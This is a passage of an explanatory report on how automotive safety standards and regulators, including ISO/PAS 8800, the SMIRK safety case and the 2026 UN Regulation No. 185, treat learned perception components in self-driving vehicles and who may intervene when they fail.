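# How safety standards and regulators treat AI in self-driving vehicles, aircraft, trains and ships, and who may intervene

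## What must be shown safe, and who can intervene

Cars, aircraft, trains and ships increasingly rely on learned components, which are parts of a system that get their behaviour from training on data instead of from rules a programmer wrote. Most safety standards for these machines are older than this practice and were written for hardware and hand-written code. The usual proofs of safety are poorly suited to learned components, and somebody may have to step in when one fails.

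A typical example is the neural network that labels pedestrians in images from a car's front camera. Engineers collect a large set of street images, annotators mark each pedestrian in them, and a training procedure adjusts the network's parameters until its output matches the marks closely enough. In the moving car, the network outputs boxes for each new camera frame, each with a score for how likely it is to contain a person. Other software, some of it hand-written, turns the boxes into a decision to brake or steer.

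A self-driving car travelling at 50 km/h on a city street at dusk may come upon a fire engine parked across its lane, with a firefighter in a reflective coat crouching over a hose by the rear wheel. The car has to stop or find a way round, and its neural network has to detect the firefighter.

### Why a learned component is hard to check

A team that builds a conventional brake controller starts from written requirements, such as that a warning lamp must light within a given time when brake pressure falls below a given value. The team traces each requirement to the lines of code that fulfil it and to the tests that check those lines. ISO 26262, the main automotive standard for faults in electronics and software, rests on this kind of work, and ISO/PAS 8800 is a newer companion for AI. Nobody can write a complete requirement for recognising a pedestrian. A person may crouch, carry a ladder,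 stand half behind a wheel, or appear only on a poster on the side of a bus, which should not count as a pedestrian. The annotated images serve as the specification instead, including any gaps in them and mistakes by the annotators.

Testers of ordinary software also measure code coverage, the share of a program's statements or branches that their tests have run. Low coverage is a useful warning because an untested branch may contain an error. But a neural network performs mostly the same multiplications and additions on every image, so a single photograph of an empty road can bring statement coverage close to 100%. Whether the network detects a firefighter depends on its parameters, which coverage does not measure.

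Errors also concentrate in inputs that nobody sampled. Suppose a test set of 100,000 images includes 20 emergency scenes, and the network misses the person in half of them. Those ten misses lower the overall score by only a hundredth of a percentage point, too little for anyone reading the average to notice. A dedicated test set helps, but supporting a miss rate below about 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence takes 3,000 emergency scenes without a single miss. That result applies only to scenes that resemble the test scenes. Testing with red fire engines in daylight, for example, shows little about how the network handles a yellow one at dusk.

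All such figures apply to only one version of the network. A manufacturer can freeze the parameters before release, so that every car of the type runs the network the engineers tested. Each update then introduces a new component, and the engineers must decide which of the old results still apply. If a component keeps learning in use, its parameters change on the road. Two cars that were identical when they left the factory may then react differently to the same fire engine a year later, and the original test results no longer describe either car. When people say that a fleet "learns", they often mean that cars send in recordings, engineers retrain the network centrally, and the company releases another frozen version.

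### Levels of automation and their limits

If a vehicle's system fails to detect a firefighter, the resulting harm depends partly on who is driving. The usual terms for describing this come from J3016, a document by the engineering society SAE International that sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. The September 2026 edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), has new one-line descriptors, which SAE expressly separates from the full definitions.

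A Level 2 system is driver-supervised. It supports the driver with both steering and speed, but the driver must watch the road continually, intervene when needed, and remain responsible. If the network misses the firefighter, the driver has to brake. Drivers do not always understand this. FIA, the world federation of motoring organisations, warned in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* that people can mistake hands-free systems for self-driving ones. Some then distrust the system and switch it off, while others trust it too much and pay less attention.

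From Level 3 upwards, the hardware and software form an automated driving system (ADS), which performs the whole driving task while it is active, within stated conditions. At Level 3, a human fallback user need not watch the road but must drive after an alert or an evident vehicle malfunction. The alert is a takeover request, a signal from the system to resume driving within a set time. An earlier one-page chart by SAE International (2022) mentioned only this request. The new descriptor makes clear that the user must also respond to a malfunction they can feel, such as a suspension failure. At Level 4, the system works under defined conditions and does not rely on a human driver to reduce risk, so the car may travel empty.

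SAE assigns these roles according to the system's design, even if people behave differently. A driver who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control still has the role of driver. The level applies to the feature in use, so the same car can be at Level 2 in town and Level 3 on a motorway. Automatic emergency braking has no level because it acts only for a moment, although crash avoidance is part of what an ADS does. J3016 is a taxonomy, not a safety standard, so a company that calls its taxi Level 4 is stating who should be driving but not how well the taxi drives.

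The "defined conditions" are the operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions for which engineers designed the system. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) includes a simple case, automated valet parking, in which the domain is a parking area and the car may not exceed 30 km/h. The limits of a domain are harder to define on city streets. In the fire-engine scene, the street, the weather and the speed may all be inside the domain while the blocked lane and a firefighter's hand signals are outside it. The system has to detect that it has reached its limit, and it may depend on learned components to do so.

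When the system or its user cannot continue, the vehicle should reach a minimal risk condition, a stable state in which it has usually stopped. United Nations drafts call this a "mitigated risk condition", according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Under the EU parking rules, the car must go straight to this condition after recognised damage or misuse. If it only appears to have left its domain, for instance because of a brief positioning error, and then confirms that it is still inside, it may continue.

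A driverless taxi that has come to a stable stop can still endanger others, for example by blocking an ambulance at a fire. In July 2026 the US road safety agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), wrote to developers about "a clear pattern of driverless AVs interfering with law enforcement and other first responders". The Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026) adds that the agency had seen cars drive into active emergency scenes and block ambulances. Later that month NHTSA opened a consultation on new voluntary guidance, which may include a separate chapter for emergency responders, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

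### The safety case

Since no single test settles the matter, regulators increasingly ask for a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The law firm Sidley, in Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), contrasts it with a single bright-line performance measure. Reduced to three lines, a case for the scene on the city street might read:

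- Claim: on city streets, up to 50 km/h, the car is acceptably unlikely to hit a person near a parked emergency vehicle.
- Argument: the camera network finds people early enough for the car to stop, and a separate laser scanner triggers braking when the network misses one.
- Evidence: miss rates on emergency scenes that engineers kept out of training, and track tests with dummies in firefighters' clothing.

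The form is useful because it gives an assessor a definite argument to challenge, which can be wrong even when the evidence for each part is sound. Suppose the camera and the laser scanner each miss 1 person in 1,000. If their failures are independent, both miss the same person once in a million cases. But smoke can blind both. Suppose 1 scene in 100 is smoky, and each sensor misses 1 person in 10 in smoke and nobody in clear air. Each sensor still misses 1 person in 1,000, but both now miss the same person once in 10,000 cases, a hundred times as often as if their failures were independent.

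A safety case also goes out of date, so safety management systems and in-service monitoring are used to keep it current. A safety management system is the organisation and procedures by which a manufacturer or operator finds, controls and monitors risks. UN News (2026) reports that the new United Nations rules include audited safety management systems covering the whole life cycle. Among these rules is UN Regulation No. 185, which the United Nations (2026) sent to governments on 30 July for a six-month objection period. The EU rules oblige the manufacturer to make arrangements with the other organisations that help develop its ADS, which would include a supplier that trained the camera network. In-service monitoring means collecting and reporting safety data after a system has entered use. It can reveal scenes that testers failed to sample, though sometimes only after a near miss or a crash.

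### Approval, recall and permit

Under type approval, an authority must check and approve a vehicle type before anyone may sell or use it. Under the EU parking rules, for example, the manufacturer selects test scenarios to suit its operational design domain (ODD), while the authority sets the criteria for passing and may demand extra scenarios. Testers place the "smallest relevant object", the smallest vulnerable road user the feature can detect, in up to eight kinds of position on the car's path, including behind a curve and just past the foot of a ramp. The car must stop, then continue once the path is clear.

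This tests the behaviour of the whole car without examining the network. The manufacturer specifies the smallest object, so the result depends heavily on that declaration. The rules also call for the feature to avoid all collisions with people and obstacles in its path, which tests at eight positions cannot establish. Since 2022 the EU has allowed fully automated vehicles under a scheme capped at 1,500 registrations per type a year. In March 2026 the Commission began to lift the cap, starting with valet parking.

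The United States relies on self-certification, in which the manufacturer declares that it meets the rules and the regulator, NHTSA, acts afterwards through investigations and recalls. Federal law therefore does not require an outside body to examine the network that detects pedestrians before the car goes on public roads. Under the federal transport department's September 2026 strategy, NHTSA will continue its defect investigations, recalls and oversight of crash reports, according to Mondaq's *The Road Ahead For Driverless Vehicles* (2026). The department also concedes that many of the existing standards assume a human driver, which makes them awkward to apply to a vehicle without a steering wheel or pedals.

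An operating permit allows a named company to run vehicles on certain roads. Its conditions can cover the company's staff and its dealings with the fire brigade as well as the vehicles, and the authority can suspend the permit if the company breaks them. California licenses driverless cars this way, in addition to federal self-certification.

### Five forms of intervention

All three forms of oversight work over months or years, but a car in the street may need intervention within seconds. The Level 2 driver has the least time and intervenes by override, which means that a human's input, such as braking or steering, takes effect over the system's. At 50 km/h the car covers about 14 metres each second. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes firmly, at 7 metres per second squared, will stop in about 35 metres, and a two-second glance at a phone adds another 28. The driver has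 to know that the system may not respond to the fire engine, and has to notice in time that the car is not slowing. An override does not always end automated driving. In one of the EU parking tests, a person inside the car uses the controls, and the car then continues according to the manufacturer's declared strategy.

At Level 3, the fallback user must answer a takeover request and may have been reading when it comes. If the system allows ten seconds, the car will travel about 140 metres in that time. If its sensors detect the fire engine at 80 metres, the car will reach it in under six seconds. The ADS must therefore brake by itself, and the user can only take over what comes after, such as steering round the obstruction. The user must know that the request has come, where the car is, and why the system cannot continue.

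A Level 4 taxi may have no one aboard who can help when it stops, so someone in an operations centre looks at its camera images. In remote assistance, this person gives information or permission while the system still does the driving: the assistant sees a firefighter waving traffic through and allows the car to cross the centre line. While the car is stopped, an answer within half a minute may be safe enough for the passengers, but not for an ambulance stuck behind them. The assistant has to understand the scene, the local traffic rules and exactly what the permission lets the car do. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry programme, published voluntary guidance in August on how to train, qualify and assess such staff, and AVSC (2026) lists interface design and the operators' well-being among its subjects. Even with remote assistance, the car's pedestrian network still has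 to detect the crouching firefighter as the car passes.

In remote driving, a distant human controls the steering, brakes and accelerator. The remote driver needs the same information as a driver in the seat, shown on a screen, and must also know how good the connection is. If the picture and the command together take 0.3 seconds to arrive, a car at 50 km/h moves about four metres before the remote driver's braking has any effect. At 10 km/h it moves less than one metre, so low speed makes the delay tolerable. The car must also be able to reach a minimal risk condition without help if the link drops.

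The remaining form of intervention is an order to stop or deactivate. A passenger may give it with a button, a firefighter at the roadside through a contact line, or a company's control room to a whole fleet at once. It can take seconds if the person can reach the vehicle's controls, or minutes if they must first find the right telephone number. The person giving the order needs to know where the car will come to rest and how to be sure it won't set off again. EU testers check that someone outside a self-parking car can override or deactivate it. But a stop order may be useless to a fire crew that wants the car gone. Under the parking rules, a driver can switch a halted car to manual and drive it away, but if the vehicle has no steering wheel, the crew depends on remote staff or a tow truck.

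Rules for road vehicles, aircraft, trains and ships differ in what evidence the manufacturer or operator must produce about the learned component. They also differ in which human may or must intervene during operation, by what means and within what time.

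## A pedestrian detector under the automotive safety standards

*From Failure to Alignment* (2026) uses a pedestrian-detection network paired with a hand-written braking controller as its example of a safety-critical system with a learned component. The paper lists the pedestrian's size and clothing, the lighting and the weather among the possible causes of failure. Three documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) apply to such a network. ISO 26262 covers faults, ISO 21448 covers inadequate performance when nothing is broken, and ISO/PAS 8800 adapts both to AI.

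### Hazards, integrity levels and faults

Under ISO 26262, engineers analyze the vehicle before the network. They list what the braking function could do wrong, pair each failure with the driving situations in which it could happen, and rate every pair on three scales. Severity runs from S1 (light injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries), exposure from E1 (very rare situations) to E4 (everyday situations), and controllability from C1 (almost any driver could avoid the harm) to C3 (hardly any driver could). A table in the standard converts the ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, with stricter design, review and testing at each higher level. Adding the three numbers gives the same result: 10 means D, 9 means C, 8 means B, 7 means A, and lower totals require only ordinary quality management.

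*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) identifies two hazards in SMIRK, an open-source braking system that runs only in a simulator. If SMIRK misses a pedestrian, the severity is very high, but controllability is good because the driver can still brake. If SMIRK brakes needlessly ("ghost braking"), the result can also be fatal, and the driver cannot counteract it.

SMIRK's developers did not publish an ASIL for either hazard, but the level depends partly on whether a driver can intervene. A missed pedestrian with the highest severity, the highest exposure and the easiest controllability scores 3 + 4 + 1 = 8, which is ASIL B. In a driverless taxi nobody is there to brake, so controllability becomes 3 and the same miss gets ASIL D, even though the network may be identical. The lower level assumes that a driver is watching the road. SMIRK has no display or warning sound,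 so that driver gets no indication that the network has missed someone.

ISO 26262 then deals with the faults that could lead to each hazard. These can be random hardware faults, such as a flipped bit in the memory that stores one of the network's parameters, or systematic faults, such as code that swaps width and height when it resizes the camera image. Engineers have good defences against both, such as error-correcting memory and code review.

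Now suppose that the camera delivers a sharp image of the crouching firefighter and every multiplication in the network is correct, but the score for "pedestrian" is 0.31, below the minimum of 0.448 that SMIRK requires. The network has missed a person while running exactly as built, so engineers have no fault to find. A second computer running the same network on the same image would also produce 0.31. Calling the poor training a systematic fault would require a specification that the training violated, and nobody can write a complete one for "pedestrian".

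### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448, published in 2022, fills this gap. It covers "safety of the intended functionality", which concerns hazards that arise while the system works as designed. Whether a learned component needs this standard depends on the task. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) found ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 sufficient for a network that estimates the charge in a car battery, because the system has no complex sensors. A pedestrian detector depends on such sensors, so ISO 21448 applies.

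The standard divides driving scenarios according to whether the developers know of them and whether the system behaves hazardously in them:

| | Safe | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | An adult walks upright across a dry road, and tests show that the car brakes. | Tests show that the network misses people against a low sun. |
| **Unknown** | Someone in a carnival costume crosses. Nobody tested this, but the car would brake. | A firefighter crouches behind a wheel. Nobody thought of it, and the car would not brake. |

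In the low-sun case, engineers look for the triggering condition, which is whatever in the scene sets off the failure, and decide whether the car's response is acceptable. If it is not, they change the function, for example by retraining the network, adding a sensor that glare does not affect, or narrowing the operational design domain (ODD) so that the function switches off in such light. They then verify the function against the known hazardous scenarios again.

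The firefighter case is harder because no one can write a test for a scene nobody has imagined. Engineers therefore look for surprises, for instance by driving long distances or running varied simulations. Each surprise they find becomes a known scenario, which they treat like the low sun. They can only estimate how often the remaining surprises occur. If they drive a million kilometres without a hazardous surprise, they can be 95% confident that the rate is below about three per million kilometres on similar roads. Human drivers have fatal crashes much less often than that, so even a long test drive could miss a deadly flaw. The standard also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who trusts the braking and looks at a phone, but not deliberate attacks.

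### From a safety requirement to a tested network

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ranks below a full International Standard. It leaves hazard analysis to the other standards and starts once a safety requirement has reached the AI part of the system. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises this starting point. ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that somebody has already converted the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the network, but the paper argues that nobody has done this for Level 3 systems.

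The fullest public example comes from BSI, the British standards body. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) follows a neural network that detects stop signs in camera images through most of the lifecycle. The same steps would apply to a pedestrian detector, with different figures.

**Safety requirements.** The analysis begins with a permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles, to which Hawkins assigns no value. From this, the number of signs along the way, the camera's frame rate and the car's braking distance, he derives three requirements:

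- The network must detect a stop sign on the car's path in 95% of frames in which one stands within 80 metres.
- Where there is no stop sign, the network must report none in more than 99% of frames. (The original wording is muddled, but this is the only sensible reading.)
- The detected position must lie within 1.2 metres of the true one.

Engineers cannot train a network directly on requirements stated in metres and missed signs, so Hawkins translates all three requirements into one score, mean average precision. It runs from 0 to 1 and combines how many signs the network finds, how many of its detections are right and how well its boxes fit. The network must reach 0.90 in rain, fog and glare, in bright and dark conditions, and with damaged or half-hidden signs. Because a gain on one requirement can offset a loss on another, Hawkins asks for a justification that a score of 0.90 ensures that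 all three are met, which is one of the hardest parts of the exercise.

**Data requirements.** The images must be relevant, accurate, balanced and complete. Hawkins's set has about 52,000 images of 43 types of sign on German roads, but the car is meant for Britain. The team therefore removes signs that British roads do not have and checks that the two cameras are comparable. Annotators must draw each box around the entire sign, even where a branch covers part of it. To balance the set, the team merges the rare wildlife warnings into one class and discards surplus images of speed limit signs.

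Completeness is the hardest of the four to meet, because the data must include every viable combination of the listed conditions. Rain, fog and glare have four grades each, and ambient light, obstruction and damage have three each, which makes 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. Split evenly over 43 sign types, 52,000 images come to about 1,200 per type, too few to show each sign in every combination unless many combinations cannot occur. The team found too little heavy rain and added synthetic images, using formulas for fog and generative AI for glare and rain. People then checked a random sample. Some of the evidence for the sign recognizer therefore comes from a second learned model, and that evidence is weak if the generated rain doesn't look like real rain. For pedestrians, the list of conditions would also need to include posture, clothing and things people carry.

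**Design measures.** Developers must justify their choice of technology and add protection around it. In Hawkins's example, ordinary software rejects images that are too dark or noisy, and a rejection can trigger a safe state elsewhere in the vehicle. The team starts from a network already used in an autonomous truck, trains many candidates, and picks the one with the best balance between missed signs and false detections. A log records each decision and the reason for it.

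People who had no part in the development assemble the verification images and add especially hard cases, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. The chosen network kept its score of 0.90 until artificial haze reached a strength of 0.5. Hawkins says the network should be no worse in fog than a competent human driver, but he gives no human score, so the haze test doesn't show whether the network meets that aim. If the network fails in thicker fog, the team can ask the vehicle's designers to exclude such fog from the operational design domain (ODD).

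The **assurance argument** starts at the beginning of the project and grows with each stage. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes it as the first activity in the lifecycle, alongside the safety requirements. Hawkins builds his argument from five fragments that link each claim to data sets, logs or test results. If a test fails, the team may go back and change the data, the network or the requirement.

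**Monitoring after release.** The BSI example ends before this step. ISO devotes a chapter to it, covering field data, evaluation of new risks, countermeasures, and retraining followed by new validation and approval. Developers must also re-evaluate the assurance argument periodically. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes a monitor that checks a learned perception component against formal rules while the vehicle drives, and logs each violation so that engineers can improve the model. But the log contains only what the monitor can detect. A failure may go unrecorded if the network misses a pedestrian on the pavement, no other sensor detects them, and nobody is hurt.

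### Why five frames are not five independent chances

A braking system rarely acts on a single frame. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) describes an airport-sign detector for aircraft that collects results from a fixed number of successive images before it confirms a sign. Using several images in this way can make a mediocre pedestrian detector appear very good.

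Suppose the network misses a pedestrian in 1% of frames, and the car fails to brake only if the network misses the same person five times in a row. If the errors are independent, the probability is

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0000000001,

or one in ten billion. At ten frames per second, though, the five frames span less than half a second. The firefighter is still crouching in the same coat in the same light, and whatever caused the first miss is likely to cause the next. Suppose further that one pedestrian in 10,000 is invisible to the network throughout. Then the car misses at least one pedestrian in 10,000, however many frames it takes into account. That is a million times the calculated rate.

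The calculation is more misleading for a longer sequence. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) considers a stopped car ahead. The tracking software loses the car after nine consecutive misses, and five more lead to a crash. With a 1% miss rate and independent errors, the probability of fourteen misses in a row would be 1 in 10<sup>28</sup>, which no real system could confirm. But if one car in 10,000 were invisible to the system, one in 10,000 such encounters would still end in a crash.

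The average hides these pedestrians, as it does rare emergency scenes, and Hawkins's first requirement has the same weakness. If twenty stop signs each appear in the same number of frames, a network that detects nineteen of them in every frame and the twentieth in none meets the 95% target. A tester needs many different pedestrians, and more frames of the same people are of little use. The test set needs about 30,000 people to have a 95% chance of including at least one pedestrian the network never detects.

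### SMIRK's public safety case

SMIRK dates from 2022, when ISO 21448 was still a draft and ISO/PAS 8800 did not exist. It is still useful to study because Borg and colleagues published the code, the data and the entire safety case. They followed AMLAS, a University of York method for arguing that a learned component is safe. AMLAS requires 34 documents or other pieces of evidence.

SMIRK is designed only for rural roads in clear daylight, at speeds up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. When radar detects an object less than four seconds from collision, a neural network with about 7.5 million parameters searches the camera image for a pedestrian. To prevent ghost braking for cones and other objects, a second network, the anomaly detector, checks whether the image resembles the training data. A few hand-written rules also reject implausible detections, such as flying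 pedestrians. If the first network finds a pedestrian and the detection passes both checks, SMIRK brakes at full power.

The team's data came from 4,928 scripted scenes with eight human figures and 100 with simple shapes. The team trained the network on three of the figures and kept three others for the final verification: a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker. The verification set has 208,884 images. The results below cover the main requirements, first for the pedestrian network alone and then with the anomaly detector.

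| Requirement | Network alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|
| Correct detections in at least 93% of images, within 80 m | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians in at most 7% of images, within 50 m | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections in at most 0.1% of images, within 80 m | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Two or more misses in at most 1% of five-frame sequences, within 80 m | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The network alone produced too many false detections. The anomaly detector solved that problem but raised the number of missed pedestrians within 50 metres from 165 to about 2,900. Over all distances, it added 2,762 misses, and 2,546 of them were of the construction worker. He was the only man in the verification set, and nobody in the training set was dressed like him. Borg and colleagues consider children the most troublesome group because the network often misses them beyond 80 metres. The construction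 worker is more worrying, because a device meant to make the system safer rejected him as unfamiliar, and it might do the same to a firefighter in a reflective coat. SMIRK never reconsiders an object it has rejected, so the error can persist in operation.

For the last row, the written requirement is that 99% of five-frame sequences contain no more than one miss. Borg and colleagues declare it met because their results table uses a limit of 3%, but the measured 2.3% exceeds the 1% that the written requirement allows.

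The same row shows that errors cluster. The network alone missed pedestrians in about 0.14% of the frames that contained one within 80 metres. If the errors were independent, about 0.002% of five-frame sequences would contain two or more misses. The actual figure was about 70 times as high. The tests took place in a simulator with constant weather and no traffic.

The team then tested the complete system in 25 scenes with pedestrians, chosen from 2,430 combinations so that every pair of settings appeared at least once. SMIRK began to brake at the first possible moment in all 25, including four with the construction worker, but the car hit two of the pedestrians. One ran towards the car from 20 metres away. The car was travelling at 16 metres per second and hardly slowed before the impact. The other started 15 metres ahead, and braking cut the car's speed from 11 to about 3 metres per second.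 In both cases SMIRK detected the pedestrian, but the car had too little room to stop. SMIRK did not brake for any of the simple shapes.

Borg and colleagues insist that nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle, and they did not systematically examine how the safety case would carry over to one. SMIRK is designed only for upright pedestrians, which excludes people sitting or lying on the road and presumably a crouching firefighter. All figures share one radar signature. The anomaly detector was so unreliable at short range that the team switched it off below 10 metres. With it running, the system found only 78% of pedestrians who were partly outside the image. The industrial partners were so wary of liability that the team largely removed the record of who had contributed what.

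Later work addresses some of these problems. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) criticises AMLAS because engineers must fill in its argument templates by hand, which may not scale to a vehicle with many learned components. It also says AMLAS does not fully explain how the argument for one component fits into the argument for the whole vehicle. Other papers cover larger models. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) cites SMIRK but deals with vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and text into driving actions. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) considers large language models in vehicles, where one hazard is that the model responds too late to steer the vehicle. It finds the solutions in ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 incomplete for such models.

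### The rest of the vehicle, and the coming revision

If the pedestrian detector goes into a driverless car, two broader documents become relevant. The first is UL 4600, which the American standards organisation UL first published in 2020 and which requires a safety case for the whole autonomous vehicle. It lists many topics that the case must address and calls for independent assessment. Its most useful addition for a learned component is the safety performance indicator, a measurement that shows whether a claim in the case still holds on the road. To check the claim that the camera network misses very few people, a company might count how often the laser scanner detects a person the network missed. A rising count would undermine the claim even if no one had yet been hurt.

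ISO/TS 5083 gives guidance on designing, verifying and validating a vehicle with an automated driving system (ADS). *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) lists it as a 2025 publication. According to *AI and Functional Safety* (Simkin, 2023), it concentrates on Levels 3 and 4, starts from safety goals for the whole vehicle and includes cybersecurity, which ISO 21448 leaves out. One of its annexes applies ISO/PAS 8800 to automated driving. It can therefore help derive the requirements for a network from the vehicle's goals, a step that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes has already been done. A driver-assistance feature such as SMIRK is outside the main scope of both documents.

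ISO marks the 2024 edition of ISO/PAS 8800 as "to be revised", and its successor will be a series of full International Standards. ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* (2026), on definitions and concepts, and *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* (2026), on general requirements, entered the work programme as new projects on 7 October 2026. Because these projects are at an early stage, manufacturers will have to work with the 2024 edition for some time.

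### Voluntary standards without pass marks

Companies adopt these standards by choice or because a customer's contract requires it, and the standards describe methods without setting how well a pedestrian detector must perform. According to the introduction to ISO/PAS 8800, AI has so many uses and changes so fast that ISO considers it impossible to give detailed requirements for reaching an acceptably low risk. This can leave developers to set their own targets, as happened with SMIRK. Its team took the 93% target from a worked example in the AMLAS guidance, after checking that it suited their system, and another limit is given as 1% in the requirements but 3% in the results.

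The usual reply is that a universal pass mark would be worse. Detecting a pedestrian in 95% of frames may be enough at 10 km/h with a laser scanner as backup, but far too little at 70 km/h with only a camera. A network could also meet a fixed average while missing every construction worker. Under the present approach, developers must state their own target, explain how it follows from the hazard and produce evidence for it. An assessor can challenge each step. The discrepancy in SMIRK is visible because its requirements and results are both on record.

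This answers the complaint about pass marks better than the one about voluntariness. SMIRK's record is public, but carmakers seldom publish theirs, and a safety argument does not constrain a carmaker if no outsider reads it. Regulators are beginning to use the standards. GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists a July proposal for a United Nations reference document on AI in regulated vehicle safety systems, which would discuss recurring concepts from international standards. The document would not require anyone to submit a safety case, but the 2026 United Nations regulation on automated driving requires one for approval.

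## The 2026 United Nations regulation on automated driving

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body known as WP.29, adopted two sets of rules for vehicles with an automated driving system (ADS). UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that use type approval under a 1958 treaty. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 has the same requirements but falls under a 1998 treaty, whose members include the United States, Canada and China. Neither covers driver-supervised systems, which have their own rules in UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024).

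### Two treaties and the date of entry into force

More than half of the 62 parties to the 1958 treaty voted, all of them for the rules, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. When one of these countries approves a vehicle type, manufacturers can sell it in the others without further checks. The 1998 treaty has no such mutual recognition. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each member should start its own procedure to adopt all or part of the rules, and a member that finds it cannot do so must explain why to WP.29 in writing. The United States could therefore vote for the rules and never apply them.

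Regulation No. 185 will enter into force on 30 January 2027, six months after the United Nations' official notice of 30 July 2026, unless more than one-fifth of the 62 parties (at least 13) object. A government can also accept the regulation but decline to apply it from the date it enters into force. Press reports gave different dates. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* gave the expected date as about a month after the vote. CTV News reported that François Guichard, secretary of GRVA, the WP.29 working party that drafted the rules, expected January 2027, which matches the official notice.

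According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules, the text of Regulation No. 185 consists of document WP.29/2026/137 and a list of June amendments, WP.29-199-07. Most of the amendments are editorial, but some change the requirements for fallback and data recording. The regulation covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles. The global version is document WP.29/2026/139. WP.29 also amended about ninety older regulations, partly because future vehicles may have no steering wheel or pedals.

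### The approval, step by step

When a company seeks approval for a driverless taxi, the authority starts with the company's safety management system. Under draft guidance listed by GlobalAutoRegs, the authority, or a test organisation it appoints, verifies that the company's safety policy recognises the risks of an automated driving system throughout its life and assigns responsibilities. The company must also show evidence of its commitment to safety and explain how it involves its staff. An auditor could ask, for example, who may release a retrained version of the taxi's pedestrian-detection network, and who reads a report that a car passed too close to a firefighter.

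The company then has to submit a safety case that defines the driving feature's operational design domain (ODD) and shows that the system can perform the whole driving task there without unreasonable risk. The requirements cover nominal, critical and failure situations. In a nominal situation, the taxi passes the parked fire engine at a suitable distance. In a critical one, a firefighter steps out from behind the engine. In a failure situation, a camera stops working as the taxi approaches.

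An annex lists the behaviour of others on the road that the system may have to handle. It covers animals in as much detail as pedestrians and cyclists, but the definition of "other road user" excludes animals. In May a representative of Sentient Futures, an organisation that had proposed including them, raised the matter with GRVA, and some experts there wondered whether a car would then have to respond to insects. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) records that the experts postponed the question to a later meeting.

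Evidence for the safety case comes from simulation, test tracks and public roads. Simulation can place the firefighter in thousands of positions, but its results are unreliable if the simulated camera images differ too much from real ones, so the manufacturer must show that the simulation is credible. The rules for this even cover the qualifications of individual staff. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents most carmakers in the United States, objects to this level of detail. Track tests use real sensors and brakes with a dummy in place of the firefighter, and road tests may reveal situations that nobody thought to simulate. The authority reviews the safety case and may run its own confirmatory tests.

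Once the taxis are in service, the company must promptly notify the authority of critical occurrences, send short-term reports on significant ones and report regularly on trends. The Alliance considers the thresholds too low. An injury counts if someone seeks "medical attention", which could include a person who wants a bandage from a pharmacy. Damage counts if the car needs a tow, which can happen after a minor knock to a sensor. But minor collisions are useful evidence about a learned component, because fatal ones are too rare to reveal a fault early. The European Commission wants to go further. Its proposals, which GlobalAutoRegs lists among papers for the autumn meetings, include thresholds based on how abruptly a crash changes a vehicle's speed, and a formal link between monitoring results and a review of the approval.

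The vehicle must also record safety-relevant data. Amendments that GlobalAutoRegs dates to May require this to include camera images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it. At 50 km/h, a vehicle travels nearly 100 metres in seven seconds. The images matter for a learned component because ordinary crash data, such as speed and brake pressure, can show that the taxi failed to slow but not why. With the images, investigators can see whether the firefighter was visible and rerun the network on similar input.

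### Fixed limits in the lane-keeping regulation

An older regulation, No. 157 from 2020, takes a different approach. It covers automated lane keeping, a Level 3 feature for motorways. It first applied at speeds up to 60 km/h and has allowed up to 130 km/h since 2023.

Regulation No. 157 contains many limits that a tester can check with a stopwatch and a tape measure. At 60 km/h, for example, the car must stay at least 1.6 seconds, or 26.7 metres, behind the vehicle in front. If another vehicle cuts in, the car must avoid a collision whenever the time to collision is longer than

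v / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s,

where v is the difference in speed. The other vehicle must also have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. If it is 36 km/h slower, v is 10 metres per second and the limit is 1.18 seconds. A crash after a cut-in at 13 metres is then a failure, while a crash after a cut-in at 11 metres is not.

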